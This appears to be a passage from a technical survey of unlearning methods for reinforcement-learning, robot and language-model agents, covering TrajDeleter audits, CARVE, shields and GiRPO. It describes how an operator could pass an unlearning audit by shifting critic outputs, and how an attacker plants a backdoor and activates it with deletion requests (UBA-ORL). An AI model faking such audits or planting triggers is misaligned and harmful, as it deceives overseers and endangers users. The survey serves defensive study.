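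An operator could pass the audit without unlearning anything. Suppose the critic predicts returns of about 300 along a trajectory, and the shadow agents differ from their average by at most 5. The operator adds a rule that subtracts 100 from the critic's output whenever the state comes from the forget set. The policy network still chooses the same actions, so the robot moves exactly as before, yet the audit shows complete removal.

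ORL-Auditor would detect this trick because the auditor's own critic scores the suspect's actions. It would still clear an agent that had learned to act badly on purpose, since those actions also produce an outlier. Du and colleagues found that strong random noise in a suspect's actions made their audit miss more of the agents that had trained on the data.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on TrajDeleter's effect on the critic. The audit was also tested on retrained agents, whose Q-values nobody had lowered. On average for each task, it detected 75% to 81% of the trajectories those agents had trained on and at most 4% of the deleted ones, so it does respond to training data after ordinary training. The running times and simulator returns don't depend on the audit, but they show only that the method is fast and the agent still works.

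The best evidence of forgetting that doesn't depend on the critic's estimates comes from poisoned data. Gong and colleagues corrupted the actions in up to 5% of the trajectories, which lowered the agents' average return in the simulator by 37.0% on Hopper, 7.0% on Half-Cheetah and 18.8% on Walker2D. After TrajDeleter removed the corrupted trajectories, returns in the simulator were within 2% of those of agents retrained on clean data.

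The corrupted actions in this test were bad, so an agent that learned to avoid them would recover whether or not it had forgotten the trajectories. Privacy requests often concern good actions, and learning to avoid those would not help the agent in the same way. The test also lacks a comparison with agents that simply trained further on the clean trajectories. Those agents might have recovered as well.

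### Acting badly and matching a retrained agent

Gong and colleagues state the retraining criterion as their goal but train the agent to meet the performance-loss criterion. Their measurements suggest that these two criteria conflict. They considered using the critic's prediction error as an audit but found it useless, because agents trained without some trajectories had about the same error on those as on the ones they were trained on. For example, with conservative Q-learning on Hopper, the average error was 10.9 on both. The deleted and retained trajectories came from the same policies, so there was no reason to expect a retrained agent to act badly in the states from the deleted trajectories.

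The unlearned agents' high returns are also hard to explain if forgetting means acting badly. A robot that chose the worst actions in the deleted states would often stumble in tests, because it passes through very similar states there. Perhaps the network had learned to tell the deleted states apart from similar ones, like the agents that failed in only one grid. Or the policy may have acted normally in both kinds of state, with most of the change in the critic. Comparing the unlearned agent's actions with a retrained agent's in each state would help to settle this.

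Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, made this comparison for a robot arm that had learned to carry a cup from 130 human demonstrations, 30 of which taught it to let go in the wrong place. They trained several policies without those 30 and, like Pathak and Krishna, compared the distance between an edited policy and a retrained one with the ordinary variation between training runs.

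They couldn't use TrajDeleter, because a policy that learns by copying has no critic. They did test a method based on a similar idea, which raises the policy's error on the deleted demonstrations. In one of three training runs, a moderate amount of unlearning lowered the score on a membership test to 0.65, almost the same as the retrained policies' 0.64. (Perfect detection scores 1.) But the robot's actions were further from a retrained policy's than before unlearning. With the most unlearning, the error on the deleted demonstrations was 1.83 times a retrained policy's. The membership test still didn't flag a problem, because it only ranks demonstrations by error and can't show that the errors have become suspiciously large.

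Another method trained the arm to take better actions at the points where it used to go wrong. The arm then placed the cup correctly in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 20 for a retrained policy, but the membership test still identified the deleted demonstrations perfectly. None of the edited policies Li and colleagues tested matched a retrained policy on both actions and membership test results.

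TrajAuditor has a similar limitation because it never compares the unlearned agent with retrained ones. Retraining ten agents for that comparison would take about 35 hours on the simulated robot tasks, which is too slow for every deletion request but reasonable for validating a method once.

### Deletion requests that activate a backdoor

Honoring a deletion request can also make an agent more dangerous. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who contributes trajectories to a shared dataset. Some of them plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular signal, called a trigger, is present in the agent's observations. Others keep the backdoor mostly inactive. After the agent has passed its checks, the attacker asks the provider to delete the trajectories that suppress the backdoor.

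Wang and colleagues tested this on Hopper and Walker2D with three offline algorithms. They measured how much of its return an agent lost when the trigger appeared for up to ten steps in a run. The average loss was 10% before the deletion and 33% after the provider retrained the agent from scratch without the deleted trajectories. In the clearest case, on Hopper, the trigger reduced the return by 173 points out of 3,646 before the deletion and by 934 out of 3,637 afterwards. The trigger reduced the return by only 244 points when the same number of ordinary trajectories were deleted instead.

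The effect was less clear in other cases. In two of the six combinations of task and algorithm, the trigger already reduced the return by 19% and 26% before the deletion. This reduction grew most on Walker2D, by 39 percentage points, but almost entirely because the return without the trigger rose. The attacker's trajectories also made up as much as 10% of the dataset in five combinations and 15% in the other, which is a lot for one contributor to a large project.

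TrajDeleter had a similar effect in the three combinations where Wang and colleagues tried it. The loss increased by 14 to 36 percentage points, or 69% to 91% of the increase after retraining. This is some independent evidence that TrajDeleter removes the influence of its targets, because a different group ran the experiment and measured the effect in the simulator. But TrajDeleter also trains the agent to do badly in situations like those in the deleted trajectories, and this training may cause part of the loss.

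Exact unlearning does not prevent this, because the agent retrained without the deleted trajectories also has the backdoor. An agent can therefore fully meet the retraining criterion and still be less safe than it was before the deletion.

Wang and colleagues suggest checking for trigger-related behavior just before and just after each deletion, but they don't test any defense. Such checks are difficult for a provider who doesn't know the trigger, and methods that search for unknown triggers may not help much. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that several of these methods performed poorly on ordinary backdoors in offline datasets, and that fine-tuning on clean data barely weakened those backdoors.

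The attack works only if the provider lets contributors delete selected trajectories and keeps the rest of their uploads. A provider could remove the backdoor trajectories as well by deleting everything from any contributor who requests a deletion, but an attacker with two accounts could get around this rule. The attacker must also be able to produce the trigger once the agent is in use, which is harder when a robot checks its sensors against one another.

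## Removing a strategy or habit while the task must still be done

An operator who discovers a backdoor often doesn't know which trajectories introduced it, and can describe only what the agent does when the trigger appears. To meet the non-reproduction criterion, the operator needs a way to recognize the behavior in a run and an alternative for the agent to perform instead.

### Retraining the response to a trigger

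Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, studied two-player games in which simulated ants and humanoids race, wrestle or block each other's way. An attacker has trained one player to fail when its opponent makes a certain sequence of moves. The defender can run this agent in the game but doesn't know the sequence. The method has five steps:

1. Freeze the suspect agent and train an opponent whose reward is the suspect's reward with the sign reversed.
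2. After the opponent has acted for 10 steps (40 in the ants' race), make it stand still for 50 steps. If the suspect falls over, or an ant's reward drops far below normal, the opponent has found a trigger.
3. Repeat the search from several random starting conditions.
4. Go through the failed runs and replace the suspect's actions with ones that earn a higher return.
5. Train the suspect to copy the corrected runs, mixed with ordinary ones.

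Guo and colleagues used this search to correctly sort 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each game. Step 5 also gives the agent an alternative to failing, whereas TrajDeleter's forgetting phase only pushes an agent away from its old behavior. The repaired agents' win rates were at least 3% higher than those of agents repaired with an earlier fine-tuning method.

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) repeated the repair and found it incomplete. With the trigger present, the backdoored humanoid won 34.7% of its races before the repair and 39.7% after it, compared with 47.0% for a clean agent. One likely reason is that the search accepts any sequence that makes the agent fail, which may not be the attacker's. Training on a different sequence can leave the response to the real trigger partly intact.

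### Turning a habit into a formula

A backdoor belongs to one agent, but a habit of cooperation can belong to a whole team. Wu and colleagues developed a method called CARVE for removing such habits. In one of their examples, robots share a narrow door, and the team has learned that one robot blocks it so that another can pass. The request to forget this becomes a temporal formula, a logical statement about the order of events:

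$$\varphi_f=\Diamond\big[\exists\, i\neq j:\ \text{Block}(i,\text{door})\ \wedge\ \Diamond_{\le k}\,\text{Pass}(j,\text{door})\big]$$

The diamond means "at some point", and with the subscript it means "within *k* steps". The rest means that one robot, *i*, blocks the door and a different robot, *j*, passes through it. A program computes the labels "Block" and "Pass" from the robots' positions and actions. Since *i* and *j* can be any two different robots, the formula covers every pair that could play the two roles.

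The program then compiles the formula into a monitor, a small machine that changes state after every step of a run. Here is what happens with *k* = 3:

| Step | Event | State of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody is at the door | Waiting |
| 2 | Robot A blocks the door | A blocked, 3 steps left |
| 3 | Robot A passes | A blocked, 2 steps left |
| 4 | Robot B passes | The habit has occurred |

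Step 3 doesn't count because the same robot blocked and passed, so the monitor has to store which robot blocked the door and when. CARVE adds the monitor's state to the environment's state, so its predictions can depend on whether a robot has just blocked the door, which the robots' current positions may not show.

The formula specifies the order of events but not their purpose, so the monitor records the habit even if robot A stalls in the doorway by accident and robot B passes two steps later. If the team waits until the fourth step, the monitor records nothing. The choice of *k* and the definition of "Block" therefore determine much of what the team has to forget.

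### The four stages of CARVE

**Attribution.** CARVE first estimates which robots' actions, at which moments, make the habit more likely. It trains two critics. One predicts the team's future return, *Q*ᴶ, and the other predicts the probability that the habit will occur by the end of the run, *Q*ᵠ. It then replaces some robots' actions with others that the original policy might plausibly have chosen, and checks how the predicted probability changes. Suppose A is blocking the door while B approaches it:

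| Original actions kept | Predicted probability of the habit |
|---|---|
| A's and B's | 0.8 |
| A's only | 0.3 |
| B's only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Restoring A's action adds 0.2 to the risk when B's action is a replacement and 0.6 when B's is the original, so A's score is the average, 0.4. The same method gives B a score of 0.3. These scores are called Shapley values, and they add up to the full difference of 0.7. CARVE also computes a score for the pair, 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. A positive score means that the two actions together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

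**Choice of directions.** A direction is a way of changing many of the network's weights at once. CARVE looks for directions that strongly affect the actions with high attribution scores but have little effect on the team's other behavior. It finds them by solving

$$G_f\,u=\lambda\,(F_r+\lambda_0 I)\,u$$

where *u* is a direction, *G*_f measures its effect on the habit and *F*_r its effect on retained behavior. The small constant λ₀ keeps the calculation stable, and λ is the ratio of the two effects. A direction with effects of 9 and 3 has a ratio of about 3, while one with effects of 4 and 0.5 has a ratio of about 8, so CARVE prefers the second.

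By default, the method keeps the eight best directions and limits the edit to 12% of the weights. Training then adjusts only eight numbers, which set how far to move along each direction. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the ratio doesn't show which way to move along a direction to weaken the habit, so this has to be learned during training.

**Alternative ways to cooperate.** If the robots merely stopped blocking the door, they might get stuck in front of it. CARVE therefore builds a "teacher" that chooses actions for the whole team, with probabilities

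$$\tilde\mu(\mathbf a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(\mathbf a)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,Q^{J}(\mathbf a)-\kappa\,Q^{\varphi}(\mathbf a)\big)$$

Here **a** is a joint action, π₀ is the original policy, and the defaults are β = 1 and κ = 8. Suppose the original team blocks and passes 90% of the time, for a predicted return of 5 and a risk of 0.8. The other 10% of the time, B takes a detour, for a return of 4 and a risk of 0.1. Blocking and passing gets a weight of 0.9 × *e*^(−1.4) = 0.22, and the detour gets 0.1 × *e*^(3.2) = 2.45, so the teacher chooses the detour 92% of the time. If the original team had never taken a detour, the teacher couldn't choose one either.

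Each robot then learns to copy its own part of the teacher's behavior, while a penalty keeps it close to the original policy in runs without the habit. Copying the parts separately can lose the coordination between robots. If the teacher sends robot A first half the time and robot B first the other half, two robots that choose independently will both go or both wait half the time.

Finally, CARVE runs an adversarial audit, testing the new policy with the robots' identities swapped and with new starting positions, layouts or partners. It adds any runs in which the habit reappears to the training data. The published algorithm accepts a policy once the habit's normal and worst-case rates have each fallen by a minimum amount and the policy retains enough of its return. It then merges the change into the weights, and the team runs without a monitor. The formal definition of success caps the habit's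 remaining rate, but the acceptance rule requires only a minimum reduction.

### Results on five benchmarks

Wu and colleagues tested CARVE on five standard benchmarks for teams of agents. The last column gives the share of the original return that the team kept, capped at 100%.

| Benchmark | Habit | Normal runs | Worst tested situation | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft combat | Two units attack the same enemy | 47% → 14% | 88% → 50% | 94% |
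| Overcooked kitchen | One player cooks, the other delivers | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 54% |
| Flocking robots | One robot dominates the group's movement | 36% → 16% | 79% → 22% | 100% |
| Warehouse | One robot carries while the other yields | 88% → 0% | 88% → 0% | 100% |
| Foraging | A fixed pair collects food together | 79% → 0% | 79% → 0% | 94% |

The average rate fell by 91.4% in normal runs and by 83.3% in the worst tested situations. The median performance loss was 5.9%, but the mean was about twice that because the kitchen team lost almost half its performance. That team had divided the work in every run, so it had few other routines to use instead.

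The large average reductions come mostly from the three benchmarks where the habit disappeared completely. Wu and colleagues report two more robot tasks separately, and including them lowers the average reductions to 81% and 75%. The measured rates of zero may also come from only a few runs. All the worst-case rates for StarCraft and the warehouse are multiples of one eighth, which suggests eight runs per situation. If the habit never appeared in eight runs, its true rate could still be about 30%.

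CARVE was much better than the alternatives at keeping the teams functional. In the kitchen, warehouse and foraging tasks, a simple penalty for the habit also reduced its rate to zero, but the team's return fell to zero as well. TrajDeleter preserved most of the return, but the kitchen and foraging teams showed the habit as often as before.

CARVE was also quick, at 102 to 585 times the speed of the original training.

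### Blocking the habit with a shield

An operator could leave the policy alone and block the habit as it happens. *Follow the STARs* describes a shield as a mechanism that monitors a finished policy and overrides its actions only when they would lead to a violation.<br>

The definition in *Follow the STARs* (2025) treats the policy as a black box, so the operator needs no access to its weights.

Wu and colleagues compared a shield with CARVE in a task called Passage, where robots must get through a gap in a wall. The habit to be removed is one robot waiting near the gap while another takes priority. The table also includes four methods that continue training the policy while discouraging the habit.

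| Policy | Worst-case occurrence | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.755 | 47.5 |
| With a shield | 0.341 | 29.6 |
| CARVE | 0.340 | 158.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.365 | 103.1 |
| Fixed penalty for the habit | 0.373 | 128.1 |
| Adjustable penalty | 0.512 | 133.9 |
| Constrained training (MACPO) | 0.406 | 143.5 |

The shield suppressed the habit as well as CARVE did but reduced the return by more than a third. The network kept outputting the old actions, the shield kept blocking them, and the robots made little progress near the gap. Removing the shield would also bring the old habit back. The shield made each decision 19% to 31% slower on the five benchmarks.

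However, this shield was weak because it intercepted only the action that would complete the habit, which may be too late if a robot is already moving through the gap. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build shields that can block actions earlier. They turn a rule into a monitor with "bad" states, which a run enters once it has broken the rule beyond repair, and allow only actions that can never lead there. A ban on blocking followed by passing is such a rule. With an accurate finite model of the environment and a way to satisfy the rule, this kind of shield would reduce the rate to zero, but a finite model is hard to build for robots that move continuously.

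Even a shield that guarantees safety can make a team worse at its task. Adalat and colleagues give the example of two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1, and the team earns most if the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. If each agent's action must be safe whatever the other does, both have to choose 0. They solve this by having the second agent commit to 0, which lets the first choose 1.

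Other experiments suggest that the loss in Passage isn't typical. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that shields can make teams safer while preserving or even improving their performance. Chen and colleagues had some success with a defense that simulates several replacement actions when the opponent's move resembles a known trigger, then picks the one with the highest predicted return. With this defense, the backdoored humanoid won 53.3% of its races, more than the clean agent. The backdoored ant won only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% after retraining.

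### Where the extra return came from

CARVE more than tripled the return in Passage, which is surprising for a method that removes a useful habit. Much of the gain probably came from extra training. The other four methods that continued training the policy also at least doubled the return, to between 103 and 144.

The experiments in which Wu and colleagues switched off parts of CARVE support this explanation. They report average returns over three robot tasks, but the tasks other than Passage contribute so little that the return in Passage is easy to estimate. When random weights replaced the attribution scores, that return was still about 150, although the worst-case rate fell by less than half as much on average, so the team could earn a high return without losing much of the habit. Without the teacher's alternatives, the return was about 96, so the teacher seems to contribute. After 200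 training steps instead of 800, the habit had weakened just as much on average, but the return was only about 104.

The teacher also does some ordinary reinforcement learning, because it favors actions with a high predicted return. With the default weights, a lead of more than 8 points in predicted return outweighs any difference in risk. Returns in Passage exceed 100, so the teacher may sometimes favor an action that completes the habit, unless the implementation rescales the predictions.

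There was no control in which the original policy trained for another 800 steps without a request to forget anything. Putting a shield around that policy would also make the comparison with CARVE fairer. The figure of 158.2 is uncertain. When Wu and colleagues compared the trained team with its teacher in Passage, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in return ran from −8 to 231.

### When one run in three still shows the habit

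A worst-case rate of 0.340 means that the habit still occurs in about a third of runs in the hardest situation tested. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten such runs is 98%, compared with almost 100% before unlearning, so the reduction makes very little difference for a rule that the team must never break. It is more useful when each occurrence does limited harm, as when the habit is a routine that wastes some time.

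The true worst case may also be higher, because an audit covers only the situations somebody thought to test. The rate in Passage was 0.351 when the robots' identities were swapped.

The task itself may cause part of the remainder. If only one robot fits through the gap at a time, another will often have to wait, so the request comes close to forbidding the task. The operator would then have to say more precisely what is wrong with the way the robots take turns.

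Sometimes no change to the weights can help. Wu and colleagues prove that if two situations look identical to every agent but require different joint actions, the team will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. For example, web caches can't comply with a ban on sharing one class of files unless they receive information that identifies those files.

For a strict rule, it would make sense to use CARVE first and then put a shield around the new policy. The shield would have fewer actions to reject, so it should disrupt the task less. Wu and colleagues didn't test this combination. They count unlearning as successful only if the final policy meets the request without a shield, which is a reasonable test of unlearning, but an operator responsible for safety has no reason not to use both.

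### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They are much larger than the networks in the team experiments and often learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. OpenVLA, for example, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. A visual encoder extracts features from the image, a projector converts them into a form a language model can use, and the language model outputs the movement.

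An unwanted behavior can involve all three parts. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, give the example of a robot that picks up a red cup when the instruction says blue. The robot may have misread the image, linked the wrong object to the word "blue", or learned to reach for a certain place regardless of the instruction. Their method starts from examples of the behavior to remove, examples of behavior to keep, and similar-looking scenes in which the robot's behavior should not change. It then adds small trainable adapters to the visual encoder, the projector and the upper layers of the language model, in that order. Within each part, it selects layers that matter a lot for the behavior to remove, with as little effect as possible on the rest. The training minimizes

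$$L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_{\text{feat}}L_{\text{feat}}-\lambda_f L_{\text{forget}}-\lambda_m L_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The first two terms preserve the actions the robot should keep and the image features behind them. The third increases its error on the actions it should forget, and the fourth pushes its outputs in those situations away from the original ones. Neither of the last two specifies what the robot should do instead, so a robot that stops reaching for the red cup won't necessarily reach for the blue one.

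Each table cell gives the task success rate, followed by the share of test runs with an unsafe or forbidden action. Gradient ascent only increases the error on the forget set, and NPO is a gentler version of it.

| Policy and dataset | Gradient ascent | NPO | VLA-Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Open X-Embodiment | 40%, 5% | 74%, 8% | 78%, 5% |
| OpenVLA, PushT | 22%, 3% | 65%, 7% | 69%, 4% |
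| π0-FAST, Open X-Embodiment | 38%, 6% | 72%, 9% | 75%, 6% |

VLA-Forget offers the best balance of the three, but Ranjan and Polyzou don't report success or violation rates for the policies before unlearning, so the size of the improvement is unknown. There was some over-unlearning, since OpenVLA's accuracy on retained actions in the first dataset fell by 21 percentage points. The evidence for editing the visual encoder is also weak. Editing only the projector and language model gave 77% success and 6% violations, a difference within the normal variation between training runs.

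### Damage to other skills

Accuracy on recorded actions may not reveal damage that builds up over a whole run, because one slightly wrong movement changes what the robot sees next. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed one skill at a time from a simulated robot with ten skills and ran full trials of all ten. To remove a skill, they trained a copy of the network on it, recorded how the weights changed, and subtracted a multiple of that change from the original policy.

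This suppressed five of the ten skills while leaving the others at least partly usable. It failed to suppress three others, and removing either of the last two made the robot fail at almost everything. For the five successful removals, the robot failed at the target skill in all 20 trials from new starting positions. But its other skills kept only 52% of their original success rate on average, ranging from 78% in the best case to 4% in the worst.

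Wang and colleagues also compared several ways to remove the skill of opening a drawer. Every method in the table reduced successful openings to 0 out of 20.

| Method | Average success on the other nine skills |
|---|---|
| Before removal | 93.3% |
| Subtraction | 73.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained examples (Gradient-Difference) | 88.3% |
| Retraining without the drawer task | 95.6% |

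Unlike Ye and colleagues' retrained agents, the retrained robot failed at the task it had never practiced, apparently because the other nine tasks don't teach it to open a drawer. Retraining can therefore remove a distinct skill, and here it did not harm the others.

Measurements on recorded data would have been misleading. In one comparison, error on demonstrations rose less after an edit that ruined the whole policy than after an edit that removed the target skill and left another skill working.

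### Carrying an object that isn't there

Some bad habits make a robot worse at its own task. A robot may close its gripper on empty air, move to the plate as if it were holding the bowl, and open the gripper over it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this state hallucination. Their method, SOUL, looks for activity inside the network that accompanies the habit and trains the policy to suppress it:

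1. Record the network's internal activity in three kinds of run: successes without hallucination, failures with it and failures without it.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes this activity as a combination of a few features. It has 4,096 features to choose from and uses at most 100 at a time.
3. Measure how strongly each feature responds to each region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object, and record its peak in every run.
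4. Score each pair of region and feature by its average peak in hallucination failures, minus the mean of its averages in the other two kinds of run. For averages of 6, 1 and 2, the score is 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. Further terms favor features that are weak in successful runs and in ordinary failures.
5. Choose the five pairs most closely linked to hallucination and the five most closely linked to success.
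6. Train small adapters on the policy to weaken the first five in failed runs and strengthen the other five in successful runs.

Lee and colleagues tested OpenVLA and another policy, π0.5, on simulated tasks that involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere else.

| Policy | Measure | Before | Gradient ascent | SOUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Runs with hallucination | 70.0% | 84.0% | 44.0% |
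| OpenVLA | Task success | 26.0% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| π0.5 | Runs with hallucination | 40.0% | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| π0.5 | Task success | 41.9% | 4.8% | 54.3% |

In 50 runs on a real robot arm, the rate of success without hallucination rose by 20 percentage points. The improvement in task success is unsurprising because this habit caused many of the failures. By contrast, the kitchen team's division of work was useful, and removing it reduced its performance.

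Most of the effect seems to come from suppressing the hallucination features. Without the training that strengthens the success features, average task success fell only from 56.2% to 55.2%. Gradient ascent did badly because it penalizes every action in a failed run, including the sensible ones.

After unlearning, the habit still appeared in 44% of OpenVLA's runs, and about 11% of the previously correct behavior went wrong. Lee and colleagues tested only pick-and-place tasks, so they don't show whether the robot can still open a drawer. A useful comparison would be a policy simply trained for longer on the successful runs, since extra training alone may have produced much of the gain in Passage.

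## Removing action sequences from language-model agents

In a language-model agent, the policy is a language model that reads a description of the situation and writes an action, which a program then carries out. Most unlearning research on language models is about removing facts, such as details about a private person, but this may not stop an agent from repeating a series of steps. Yingdan Shi and Ren Wang try to remove the steps themselves in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*. Their method, GiRPO, adds the unwanted series of steps to the agent's training and gives it the lowest reward.

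### From text to actions

Shi and Wang ran most of their experiments in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text. In one task, the agent must put an alarm clock on a desk. At every step, the model receives the task, its earlier observations and actions, and a list of available actions. It writes some reasoning and picks an action such as "go to dresser 1", and the program returns a description of what the agent finds there. The policy gives the probability π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) of each action *a*ₜ after the history *h*ₜ. It needs the whole history because the latest observation doesn't show, for example, which drawers the agent has already searched.

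An agent usually receives its reward at the end of a run. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of 10 for a completed task, 0 for a failed one and a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* that a run can last 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent therefore has to learn from one number which of its many choices were good.

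### Scoring each run against the others

TrajDeleter relied on a critic to judge actions. For a language model, the critic is typically another network of about the same size, which takes a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without one. The agent attempts the same task *N* times, and the advantage of run *i* depends on how its reward *R*ᵢ compares with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

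Suppose six of eight runs earn 10 and two earn 0. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so each successful run has an advantage of +0.58 and each failed run has an advantage of −1.73. Training then makes every action in the successful runs more likely and every action in the failed runs less likely. If all eight runs earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task.

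For each action, training maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent collected the runs. The clip function limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, training gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% likelier, or a bad one more than 20% less likely, until the agent has collected new runs. A separate KL penalty keeps the policy close to a fixed reference model.

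GRPO gives each run a single score, so it can reinforce a harmful step in a successful run. If one of the six successful runs above were the poisoned alarm-clock run, its microwave step would get the same +0.58 as the useful steps.

Feng and colleagues give finer feedback by also comparing actions that the agent took in the same state in different runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 77.6% to 90.8%. The method might slightly discourage the microwave step because a detour delays the reward, but it cannot detect that the step is harmful.

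### Adding the forbidden run to the group

GiRPO stands for group-injected relative policy optimization. For each task with a forbidden run, it changes GRPO as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task several times. GiRPO discards any attempt that exactly repeats the forbidden run.
2. GiRPO adds the forbidden run to the group as if the agent had just produced it. Its reward is *r*_f = min(*r*) − δ, slightly below the lowest real reward.
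3. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the real runs only, and scores those runs as usual.
4. It scores the forbidden run with the same μ and σ, but doesn't let the score fall below −λ:

$$A_f=\max\left(\frac{r_f-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},\ -\lambda\right)$$

The small constant ϵ prevents division by zero. Without the first step, a successful copy of the forbidden run would earn the full reward, which would cancel part of the penalty.

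Shi and Wang illustrate the method with four real runs, each with a reward of 10. They set δ and λ to 0.1, so the forbidden run gets a reward of 9.9.

| Method | Advantage of each real run | Advantage of the forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, real runs only | 0 | not in the group |
| GRPO with the forbidden run | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| GiRPO | 0 | −0.1 |

If ordinary GRPO includes the forbidden run, the mean reward is 9.98 and the standard deviation is 0.04. Each real run is 0.02 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.02/0.04 = +0.5. The forbidden run is 0.08 below the mean, so its advantage is −2.0. Training would then reinforce all four real runs, although none did better than the others. A smaller δ wouldn't help, because it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor. With *G* identical real rewards, the advantage is always +1/√*G* for each real run and −√*G* for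 the forbidden run.

Under GiRPO, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 0. The forbidden run is 0.1 below the mean, and dividing this difference by a number close to zero gives a huge negative score. The limit raises the score to −0.1.

The limit largely determines the size of the penalty. When Shi and Wang set both δ and λ to 1, the forbidden runs' advantages averaged −0.995, so the low reward does little except make the score negative. When they removed the limit, values of δ up to 10 made little difference, but success fell dramatically at a δ of 100. They support step 3 with algebra but don't test GiRPO without it, so the step's practical importance is uncertain.

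### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Shi and Wang compare GiRPO with methods designed to remove facts. The simplest is gradient ascent, which increases the model's prediction error on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, used it to remove invented author biographies from a language model. The model's general performance quickly fell to zero, and its output became gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse and attribute it to training updates that don't shrink after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer.

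Their alternative, negative preference optimization or NPO, minimizes

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+u^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad u=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where *y* is the unwanted answer to prompt *x*, π_ref is the original model and β sets how quickly the push fades. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2*u*^β/(1 + *u*^β). With β = 1, this weight is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely. The loss can't fall below zero, whereas gradient ascent can increase the error without limit.

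GiRPO is closer to gradient ascent than it first appears. At the start of each round of updates, ρ is 1, so the push on the forbidden run is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by a small constant. Shi and Wang argue that their method treats the run as a whole, while the older methods split it into separate examples and lose the links between steps. This argument is weak because each of those examples includes the earlier steps as context. The log-probability of the agent's choices in a run *τ* is the sum

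$$\log\pi(\tau)=\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$$

so lowering the terms one by one also lowers the probability of the whole sequence.

More importantly, GiRPO keeps training the agent to complete the tasks that have forbidden runs. If the penalty starts to cause failures, the failed runs get negative scores and the successful ones get positive scores, which pulls the policy back toward finishing the task. The small penalty and the clip on ρ also prevent sudden changes. But unlike NPO's penalty, GiRPO's doesn't fade as the forbidden run becomes rare, so very long training might still do damage.

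### Results in the household and the online shop

The ALFWorld experiments used 3,553 tasks of six types. Shi and Wang started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters that had already learned to do these tasks well. In one experiment, the agent had to forget one run for each of the 650 "Clean" tasks. In these tasks, the agent finds an object, cleans it and puts it somewhere.

They measured forgetting with two scores. Exact match is the share of new runs that repeat all the forbidden actions in order. For judged similarity, GPT-4o-mini compares the strategy of a new run with that of the forbidden one, allowing for small differences in order or wording. Even the original agent repeated its forbidden runs only about a third of the time, because it chooses actions partly at random.

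| Method | Success on Clean tasks | Exact match | Judged similarity | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 91.5% | 33.9% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 76.6% |
| NPO | 1.2% | 0.5% | 13.6% | 85.6% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 19.9% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| GRPO on other tasks | 92.2% | 23.4% | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| NPO with GRPO on other tasks | 82.5% | 12.2% | 67.4% | 89.0% |
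| GiRPO | 88.4% | 1.4% | 60.5% | 88.5% |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the agent to prefer a substitute run to the forbidden one. Agents trained with gradient ascent and NPO had the lowest similarity scores, but they almost never finished a Clean task, so they had little chance to repeat a successful run. GiRPO nearly eliminated exact copies, and its success rate fell by only three percentage points.

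The comparison is somewhat unfair to NPO and gradient ascent. Their retained examples came only from the other five task types, whereas GiRPO continued to train on the Clean tasks for reward. When Shi and Wang added alternative runs of the Clean tasks to NPO's retained examples, its success on those tasks rose from 1.2% to 87.9%, with an exact match of 12.0%. Most of NPO's collapse on the Clean tasks therefore came from the choice of retained data, though this version also reduced success on the Cool tasks from 83.7% to 63.6%.

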